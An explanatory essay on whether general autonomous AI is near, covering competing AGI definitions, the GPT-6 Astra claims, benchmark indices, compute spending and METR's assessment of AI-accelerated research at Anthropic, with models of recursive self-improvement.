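# Is general autonomous AI close? The evidence from quantum computing, specialised systems and capability trends

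## What would count as a general and autonomous AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches capable humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997, in a little-noticed article on military automation. A few years later, a group of researchers arrived at it independently when Shane Legg, a future co-founder of DeepMind, proposed it as a book title. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), they wanted a name for the field's original ambition because people had begun calling chess programs and spam filters artificial intelligence too.

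Definitions of AGI have multiplied since then. They differ so much that in September 2026 well-informed people could look at the same model and disagree about whether AGI existed.

That model was GPT-6 Astra, which the American company OpenAI released on 3 September. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train the model, wrote without qualification that AGI had arrived.

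Neither man gave a test, as *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (AGI Society, 2026) pointed out a week after the launch. Brockman came closest in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He called AGI "blurry" and expected Astra, or the model just before or after it, to cross most people's threshold. That standard depends on where most people set the threshold. In March, Huang had accepted a definite but eccentric test. According to Fortune (2026), the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang replied that AGI in this sense was already here, then added that the company need not stay that valuable.

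The objections were about as imprecise as the claims. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, according to Fortune (2026). Huang plainly does, which is a good reason to give his word little weight but not to think he is wrong. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told the Australian magazine Information Age that he expected people to find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot, but he did not name one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term" while also suggesting that it was "sort of" here.

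### How developers make these models

Astra comes from a line of general-purpose models that began as large language models. A large language model is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes a passage of text and gives a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Developers set the adjustable numbers in stages.

Developers pretrain a model by running it over an enormous body of text and adjusting its parameters to reduce the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. This penalty is near zero when $p$ is close to 1 and grows without limit as $p$ falls towards zero. Predicting the word after "The capital of Mongolia is" requires some geography as well as grammar, so training on this simple objective can give a model knowledge of many subjects.

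Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers call a simulated task with an automatic score a reinforcement learning environment. One example is faulty software with a set of checks for the repair. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to years of investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to do what people intend). Once training ends, the numbers normally stay fixed, so anything the model learns on the job must be stored elsewhere, for instance in notes it can reread.

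Most of the evidence about what these models can do comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests office workflows. These scores can't be directly compared to judge whether Astra is better at mathematics than at office work, because whoever wrote each benchmark chose how hard to make it. A model's training data may also have included the tasks or near copies of them, which could inflate its score.

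### Performance, generality and autonomy

The question of whether a general autonomous AI is close conflates how well a system performs, how many kinds of task it covers, and how much it does unaided. A system can easily be strong in one of these and weak in another. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, as Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), while the first large language models were general even though they could barely write a coherent paragraph.

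Some of the disagreement over Astra is about which of these should count, so people could agree on every fact about the model and still give different verdicts. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, sets almost no minimum level of performance. He argues that mastering next-word prediction takes so much knowledge of the world that a user can then ask the model for nearly anything. On that view AGI arrived years ago, and he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig said so in a 2023 essay. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, judges a system by how efficiently it learns rather than by its range. He argues that a truly intelligent system should learn far more from far less reading. Musser also quotes Ben Goertzel, another of that group, who has used Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, but faster.

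Performance and generality need separate measures. Suppose there are ten fields of intellectual work, each with the same number of tasks, spread evenly from trivial to very hard. A calculator-like system solves every task in one field and none in the others. A weak language model solves the easiest tenth of the tasks in every field. Both solve 10% of all tasks, but only the language model is general in any ordinary sense.

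Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, start from exactly this kind of average. They write the generality of a model $M$ as

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)],$$

where $f_M(t)$ is the model's performance on task $t$, from 0 to 1, and $Q$ is the distribution from which the tasks come. Both systems above get 0.1. To tell them apart, Dhar and colleagues borrow a second measure from earlier work by José Hernández-Orallo and others. They plot average success against difficulty and compute the spread $S_M$ of that curve; generality is then $\Gamma_M = 1/S_M$. The language model's curve sits at 1 for the easy tasks and drops to 0, so its spread is small. The calculator's curve runs flat at 0.1 all the way to the hardest tasks. With difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1, the language model comes out ten times as general as the calculator while being no more successful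 overall.

A weakness of this measure, and of every other measure of this kind, is that somebody has to choose $Q$ and rank the tasks by difficulty, and a ranking that suits people may not suit machines. For example, multiplying two twelve-digit numbers is hard for a person but trivial for a chip.

Autonomy is separate from generality. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) describe it as the capacity to operate without external guidance. They find that leading companies differ in how they define an agent, meaning an AI that acts on a user's behalf. OpenAI emphasises the result (the system accomplishes the task independently), while Anthropic emphasises who decides the steps (the model directs its own process and use of tools). The difference matters in practice because a system can direct its own steps and still need a person to notice that it has gone wrong. For replacing supervised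 work, the useful measure of autonomy is how much a system does without human direction, correction or rescue.

Narrow systems can be highly autonomous in this sense, as when a chess engine plays a whole game without help. Early chatbots, by contrast, covered most subjects but did nothing until someone typed the next question. Brockman's case for Astra relies on its ability to operate ordinary software through the screen, which Fortune (2026) reported he thought might mark the start of the AGI era. This ability mainly widens the range of tasks the model can attempt, because it can now work in programs that previously needed a purpose-built connection. It doesn't show how often the model completes those tasks correctly or how long it can work alone.

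### Definitions with a pass mark

The best-known short definition of AGI is in OpenAI's charter, which describes it as highly autonomous systems "that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To qualify, a system has to be good, broad and independent. But the definition requires deciding which work counts as valuable. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age that the answer depends on wages, regulation and whatever a society chooses to reward. OpenAI has also used the phrase "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asks which humans, at what, and with which tools. Nobody could use either definition as a test without first settling these questions.

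In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed defining AGI by levels rather than a single threshold. Their paper, *Levels of AGI*, rates systems separately on breadth, performance and autonomy. The performance levels are "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person), "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult), "expert", "virtuoso" and "superhuman". The paper places the chatbots of 2023 at the emerging level of general AI. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel also treat generality as a matter of degree, with five levels. Schemes like these resolve much of the September disagreement, because Agüera y Arcas can be right that general AI exists at a low level and Walsh can also be right that no system yet matches people in all areas.

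Graded definitions can also apply the term AGI to quite limited systems. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester counts Astra as AGI at the first of four stages, where a system acts effectively within a specific domain and under close supervision. A system could meet this standard without being general or autonomous, so Forrester's verdict doesn't bear on whether an AI can do almost any intellectual work alone.

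The most detailed definition comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. Their standard is the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make it measurable, they take a theory of human intelligence that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results, and from it they draw ten broad abilities worth ten points each. An AI with 100 points is AGI. Their results for two OpenAI models were these:

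| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new information, the ability to learn something today and remember it next week. The total is a simple sum, so a model that lacked only this ability would score 90, even though an employee who remembered nothing from one day to the next would need constant supervision.

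Whether that zero still holds depends partly on what counts as memory. Brockman told Stratechery that, as long as the system adapts, it is a detail whether a model stores what it learns in its internal numbers or in a written scratchpad. Hendrycks and colleagues designed their tests to measure underlying ability rather than what they call compensatory strategies, and a scratchpad looks a lot like one. Brockman's view seems more useful for judging whether a system can work unsupervised, provided that the notes actually work as memory.

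The score has other limits. Hendrycks and colleagues say that it leaves out physical skill and specialised economic know-how, and that it does not directly predict automation. Tests designed for people may also mean something different for machines. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that IQ scores often predict people's success at school and work because human abilities tend to occur together, and AI abilities do not in the same way. The scores are also old. The project page from Hendrycks and colleagues lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% figure measures a 2025 model and should not be used as a score for Astra.

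Marcus prefers a list of concrete feats. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, drew up ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks include mastering the basics of almost any new video game within hours, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, turning arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check, and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. The list's strength is its variety, since a developer can't pass by excelling in one field. But nearly every human would fail to make a Nobel-calibre discovery, so a system could match capable people in every field and still miss some of the ten. Failing the test would therefore be weaker evidence against AGI than passing it would be in favour.

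The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, assessed Astra against tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. It acknowledges that no test is generally accepted. Its table lists only evidence from earlier GPT models for the two oldest kinds of test it includes, Alan Turing's imitation game and a test of whether a machine can originate something its designers cannot explain. The society found direct results for Astra in reasoning, computer use, software, science and professional work. These include ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar environments, on which Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the software around the model. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on other proposed dimensions.

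Tests that nobody has run support neither side, and some of them matter little here. The "coffee test", in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee, is mostly about robotics. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson's employment test, which measures whether machines can do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, is much more relevant. The society also warns about adding up achievements across systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. A different, unreleased model produced the solution, and Astra formalised and verified the proof. The Marcus-Brundage task on proofs requires this kind of work, but doing it for one proof is far from doing it for arbitrary proofs.

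### Why models get better at many things at once

No one can test every intellectual task, so any claim about generality involves extrapolating from tested tasks to untested ones. How far to extrapolate depends on why models improve broadly. New models tend to improve at mathematics, coding and general knowledge together, so closely that a single number predicts most of a model's benchmark results fairly well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* sets out two possible reasons for this pattern.

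The deep explanation is that one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. The contingent explanation is that there are many separate abilities, each needing its own work, which rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay for all of them. Dhar and colleagues write performance on task $t$ as $g_t(I(M))$, where $I(M)$ stands for whatever hidden traits the model has. Under the deep explanation, $I(M)$ is a single number, and raising it improves performance on every task, while under the contingent explanation it is a long list of numbers, each affecting only its own tasks. They think evaluators can measure generality without assuming any hidden trait. That is true, but predicting performance on an untested task requires some such assumption.

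AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. By contrast, early large language models overtook specialised programs on one language task after another, although their developers had mostly trained them just to predict text.

Epoch AI finds a modest hint of support for the contingent explanation in the pattern that remains after removing the general trend. This pattern separates Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively strong at multi-step computer tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, from several OpenAI models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, which did not automatically make its models excel at mathematics. The pattern is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI gives it little weight. It regards the heavy spending on training data and environments for particular industries as possibly stronger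 evidence, but notes that developers might spend this way even if such training carried over well to other tasks. A benchmark unlike anything in the training data would be a better test, but outsiders can't easily build one because they don't know what the training data contain.

AGI is still possible if the contingent explanation is right. Epoch AI doubts that anything in principle prevents developers from training models on everything people want done, as long as the money lasts. But developers would have to pay for each improvement, and a model would be weak wherever nobody had paid for one. An AI working alone in an ordinary job will sooner or later meet a task that no developer prepared it for. If the deep explanation is right, it will usually cope about as well as its general level suggests, but under the contingent explanation its benchmark scores are little help in predicting how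 it will do.

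## The case that general autonomous AI is close

People who think a general autonomous AI is near rarely rest the claim on one model. Their argument is about a trend, and it goes roughly like this:

1. One way of training AI, applied at ever larger scale, has improved results in nearly every field that anyone measures.
2. The inputs to this training, mainly computing power and money, are still growing.
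3. When researchers have found something that models could not do, later models have usually managed it soon afterwards.
4. AI now does part of the work of AI research, so the whole process could speed up.

The conclusion is that the remaining gaps between AI and capable people will close within a few years, and perhaps much sooner if AI research accelerates. Because this argument is based on experience, its strength depends on how well each step describes what has happened so far, and it doesn't rule out an obstacle that nobody has met yet.

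### One method for many fields

In 2019 Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, published an essay called "The Bitter Lesson". He found that over seventy years, AI researchers kept building their own knowledge of a field into their programs, and general methods kept beating those programs once computing became cheap enough. In chess, programs that searched through huge numbers of moves beat programs that encoded human ideas about strategy. Much the same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton singled out two general methods, search and learning, because both keep improving as computing power grows.

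His examples support a weaker claim than the one in the argument above. Similar methods won at Go and speech recognition, but they produced a separate program each time. So the bitter lesson is a reason to expect learning and computation to beat hand-built knowledge in the next field too, but not to expect a system trained in one field to be any good in another.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that language models are already general, pointing out that these models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas now calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters language can go on to master the rest.

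One objection is that people who lose the ability to speak or understand words through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, which suggests that language is one faculty among several. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models, and that these models can use other software for tasks they do poorly.

The reply seems right about how the models work, but it mostly concerns which requests a user can make. A model that accepts any request may still handle many badly. Calling on other software helps only where suitable software exists and the model identifies when to use it. Text is also an uneven record of human work, because people publish proofs and finished programs far more often than they write down how they noticed that a project was going wrong. Developers now use reinforcement learning to supply some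 of what text leaves out, which keeps the method general but requires new scored tasks for each kind of work.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Showing that results have improved nearly everywhere requires a common scale. A single benchmark is a poor one because models all score near zero when it is too hard for them and near 100% when it is too easy, so it can distinguish between models only for a while. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

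Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ says how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With $\alpha_b = 1$, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88%, one four units above scores 98%, and one six units above scores 99.8%. The last two are as far apart in capability as the first two, but the benchmark barely separates them.

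Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the values of $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so nobody had to set the difficulties by hand. This method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models' scores link their benchmarks.

The scores give only relative positions, because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Someone therefore has to choose a zero point and a unit. Ho and colleagues put the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense in language. For the public index, which has no maximum, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

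On the original scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The best available models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues' formula does not include dates or computing power, so they found the steady rise without assuming it.

In September 2026 Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, which is 17 points above GPT-5, released in August 2025. That gain is nearly as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. It works out to about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the leading models since September 2024, so released frontier models kept improving at roughly their recent pace. That pace was already fast by earlier standards. Benjamin Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI believes a faster trend began in early 2024. He adds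 that people were saying at the time that pretraining had hit a wall.

### What the index leaves out

A steady rise in the index can't be evidence that a single underlying ability is improving, because its formula assumes each model has a single capability. Ho and colleagues say that real models are not like this and that they chose the assumption for simplicity. The index would rise in the same way if developers were improving twenty unrelated skills at similar rates.

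The formula accounts for 71% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. Some of the remaining variation is linked to which company made the model, similar to the Claude pattern that Epoch AI found. Claude models scored higher than predicted on a test of repairing software and lower than predicted on one that uses images, where Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted. Ho and colleagues, too, treat this as only weak evidence of specialisation.

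Epoch AI acknowledges that a model can excel in its own field and still get a low score, so the index is a poor measure of specialised systems. It can also overrate models that developers have tuned to popular benchmarks. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards, which reduces the effect of companies reporting only their best results. Neither step corrects for tuning done during training.

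Most importantly, Epoch AI's index has no score that marks AGI, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues' scale has a target of 100 points. Nobody has established what a model with 167 points on the index still lacks, or whether 180 or 250 would be enough to do an ordinary job. According to Epoch AI, when the index launched, five points roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete. But the index covers only tasks that somebody has turned into a benchmark scored between 0 and 1, so a model could completely lack an ability that no benchmark in the index tests and still score just as high.

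The index supports the claim that AI has improved broadly across the things people test. The argument that general AI is close also depends on untested abilities improving at the same rate, which the index doesn't support.

### Compute and money

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Not all of this pays for AI, but sales of AI chips are also rising. Fortune reported that Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to late July was $96.2 billion, more than twice that of a year earlier, and that $89 billion of it came from data centres.

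More spending does not bring a proportional improvement, however. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that a language model's prediction error falls roughly as $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the computing used to train it. At that rate, ten times the computing reduces the error by about 11%, and the next 11% takes another tenfold increase. Steady progress from scale alone therefore requires inputs that keep multiplying. This doesn't mean progress is slow, because a small fall in the error can bring a large gain in what a model can do. Better algorithms also offset some of the need for more computing by getting more out of the same chips.

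Capital expenditure can't grow by 77% a year for long unless customers eventually pay for it. The evidence that they will is mixed. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Investors may be willing to wait, but a long wait would put the second step of the argument at risk.

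Companies could also choose to slow down. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Such a slowdown would delay general AI without showing that it was technically far off.

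A shortage of inputs looks unlikely to stop AI progress over the next year or so. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, examined this question inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing or data over the following 12 months. Its researchers were not confident in this conclusion, because their view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic gave them more detail (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

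### How quickly measured gaps close

Ho and colleagues observe that most AI benchmarks saturate within years of their introduction, and some within months. This is much of the reason for building an index. Scores can rise very quickly. For example, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was below 1% in March 2026, and Astra reached 62.7% six months later.

Newer models can do much of what GPT-4 couldn't do in 2023. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 scored 0 for both on-the-spot reasoning and hearing, while GPT-5 scored more than half marks for each. These gains seriously weaken the argument that a particular weakness is permanent because current models have it. But the score for long-term memory storage stayed at 0. The record therefore supports a strong presumption that a measured gap will narrow, though we can't tell from it which gaps will narrow slowly.

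Gaps also appear to close faster than they really do, for two reasons. The first is statistical. When a benchmark is new and very hard, almost every model scores near zero, and the formula behind Epoch AI's index can't distinguish a very hard benchmark from an even harder one. With $\alpha_b = 1$, a model four units below the benchmark's difficulty scores 1.8% and one six units below scores 0.2%. On a set of 50 problems, that is the difference between about one correct answer and none. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. A gap that looked enormous may therefore have been moderate, which would make its rapid closing less impressive.

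The other reason is that developers put effort into closing gaps that have been published. Once a benchmark is widely used, they have a commercial motive to do well on it, and they can build training tasks that resemble it. Finding out how quickly models overcome weaknesses in general would require looking at weaknesses that nobody was trying to fix, and there is much less evidence about those.

Benchmarks are also starting to become too easy for the strongest models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 METR study of publicly available models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that abilities useful for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. This makes it hard to tell whether the strongest models have few serious weaknesses left or whether existing tests no longer reveal them.

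### How much AI research AI does

The last step of the argument matters most for the timing. If AI speeds up its own development, progress that would take a few years at the recent rate could take much less time.

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models "lead" under human supervision. In September 2026 it reported that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The rise is large, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and leading work is different from choosing or checking it. The share of work that AI leads also doesn't directly show how much faster the research goes. Handing a quarter of a project to AI would not shorten it if the other work determined when the project finished.

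In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how much more research each person gets done as a result. Assuming that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, he found that coding agents more than doubled research output per person in every economic model he considered. Other people at METR disagree with him. In a cruder model than his, where research output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code gives twice the research. With the fifth root, it gives about 1.5 times. The gain is smaller if AI-written code is longer or less useful than the code people used to write.

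Staff estimates are far higher. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees using its best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with the model Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because the employees put little effort into them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that even a fourfold gain, taken literally, means Anthropic would do equally well without any AI assistance if each employee got four hours of work done in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely.

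Even if the poll answers are accurate for the tasks people had in mind, the company's overall gain could still be modest. If half the time needed to improve a model used to go on work that staff now do 12 times faster, and the other half on waiting for experiments to finish, improving the model now takes $0.5 + 0.5/12 \approx 0.54$ of the original time. The whole process is then about 1.85 times as fast.

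### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), in a private version of the same report Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called exceeding two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Any such estimate is uncertain by far more than the difference between 1.97 and 2, so Anthropic's statement that it had not doubled its pace was much less informative than it sounded.

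METR then made its own estimate. Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, examining internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. They took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. The result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November and is the best outside evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up AI research.

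METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. As Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) relates, the result varied considerably with the choice of method:

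| Estimate of the change in pace | Times the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |
| Growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, across other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

These figures seem at odds with Epoch AI's public index, on which Astra stayed near the trend. One reason is that METR could include unreleased Anthropic models, three of which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's published estimate, in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7 times, and METR attributed its own higher figure to the newer models. Anthropic also uses different benchmarks from Epoch AI. METR suggested two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4: the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic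 tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the first is right, some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration is not real.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the present acceleration, and stressed how uncertain this was. If the overall pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level. But other causes probably contributed a lot in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR also noted that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look fast by comparison.

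The public cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. The terms of access allowed Anthropic to redact anything not already public. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and said it was hard to tell by how much.

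METR's access and lack of a financial interest still give its judgement more weight than a company's claim would have. Its judgement also carries more weight because, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. In a companion study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

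### Assistance and autonomy in research

Anthropic's staff told METR that the doubled pace came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working entirely alone, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention, so a success rate for these tasks would overstate what the system could do without human help.

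Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested less well-defined work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and developers have released stronger models since. But the agents failed at the research despite succeeding at the programming, which suggests that the amount of code AI writes is a poor measure of how far it has automated research.

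The technology writer Ramez Naam raises a related objection in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even while its models improved on other tests. If he is right, AI has not yet become much better at the work that would speed up its own development, even though it writes more code and scores higher on benchmarks. METR's finding of a doubled pace counts against the strongest version of this objection, because AI can apparently speed up research considerably while doing only the easier parts. The objection is stronger against forecasts that AI will soon do the whole job.

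### Whether the speed-up can feed itself

In recursive self-improvement, AI develops better AI, which then develops still better AI with little or no human help. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's report puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that no clear bottlenecks stand in the way. This leaves out METR's important qualification that it might be missing some bottlenecks. A doubling of the pace also doesn't by itself show that the pace will double again.

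That depends on two opposing effects. A better model speeds up research, but the next improvement is usually harder to find than the last. Suppose each doubling of AI capability multiplies the speed of research by $2^a$ and the amount of research needed for the next doubling by $2^b$. Each doubling then takes $2^{b-a}$ times as long as the one before.

If $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. An endless series of these doublings would take only 41 months, so in practice something outside the model, such as a shortage of chips, would have to end the process. If the values are reversed, the doublings take 12, 17 and 24 months. AI still speeds up research in this second case, but the problems get harder more quickly than the researchers improve, so progress slows.

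Economists study this feedback in more elaborate models. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, writing for METR in July 2026, discuss a new paper on whether the effect could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. The equivalents of $a$ and $b$ in these models are hard to estimate. The equivalent of $a$ depends on how much of research AI can do and on what limits the rest. Chips are a likely limit, because experiments need them and a better AI model does not create more of them. The equivalent of $b$ depends on how quickly researchers use up the easier ideas, and the only evidence for that is past progress in a young field.

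METR's figure of two is consistent with either case, because a company that gave its researchers a much better tool would see its pace jump once, even if the feedback was too weak to produce another jump. Repeated measurements could help distinguish the two. If the pace at Anthropic kept rising through 2027 without faster growth in computing, that would favour a self-sustaining process. If it settled at around twice the old rate, that would suggest that AI had become a very good research assistant but people were still doing the work that limited the pace.

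## The case that progress is a collection of separate skills

Someone can accept that AI has improved quickly at nearly everything people measure and still doubt that general AI is close. On this view, developers have taught their models many skills, field by field, but the models have not become much better at picking up skills that nobody taught them.

The best theoretical argument for this view comes from François Chollet, an AI researcher who was at Google when he wrote it. The best practical evidence is how AI developers spend their money. Eric Drexler and Yann LeCun go further and question whether we should expect a single general system at all.

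### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, distinguishes a system's skill at a task from how efficiently it acquired that skill. We can infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because people have to learn chess, which takes general ability. The inference fails for machines. In the 1970s, many researchers thought that chess required the whole range of rational thought. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but neither the program nor what its builders had learned was useful beyond similar board games.

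Chollet says developers can "buy" skill in two ways, by building knowledge of the task into the system or by adding training data. His extreme case is a lookup table that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, the table finds the most similar stored one and plays its move. With enough stored situations, such a table can play any one game well, but it will be useless at a different game, and more data from the first game won't change that.

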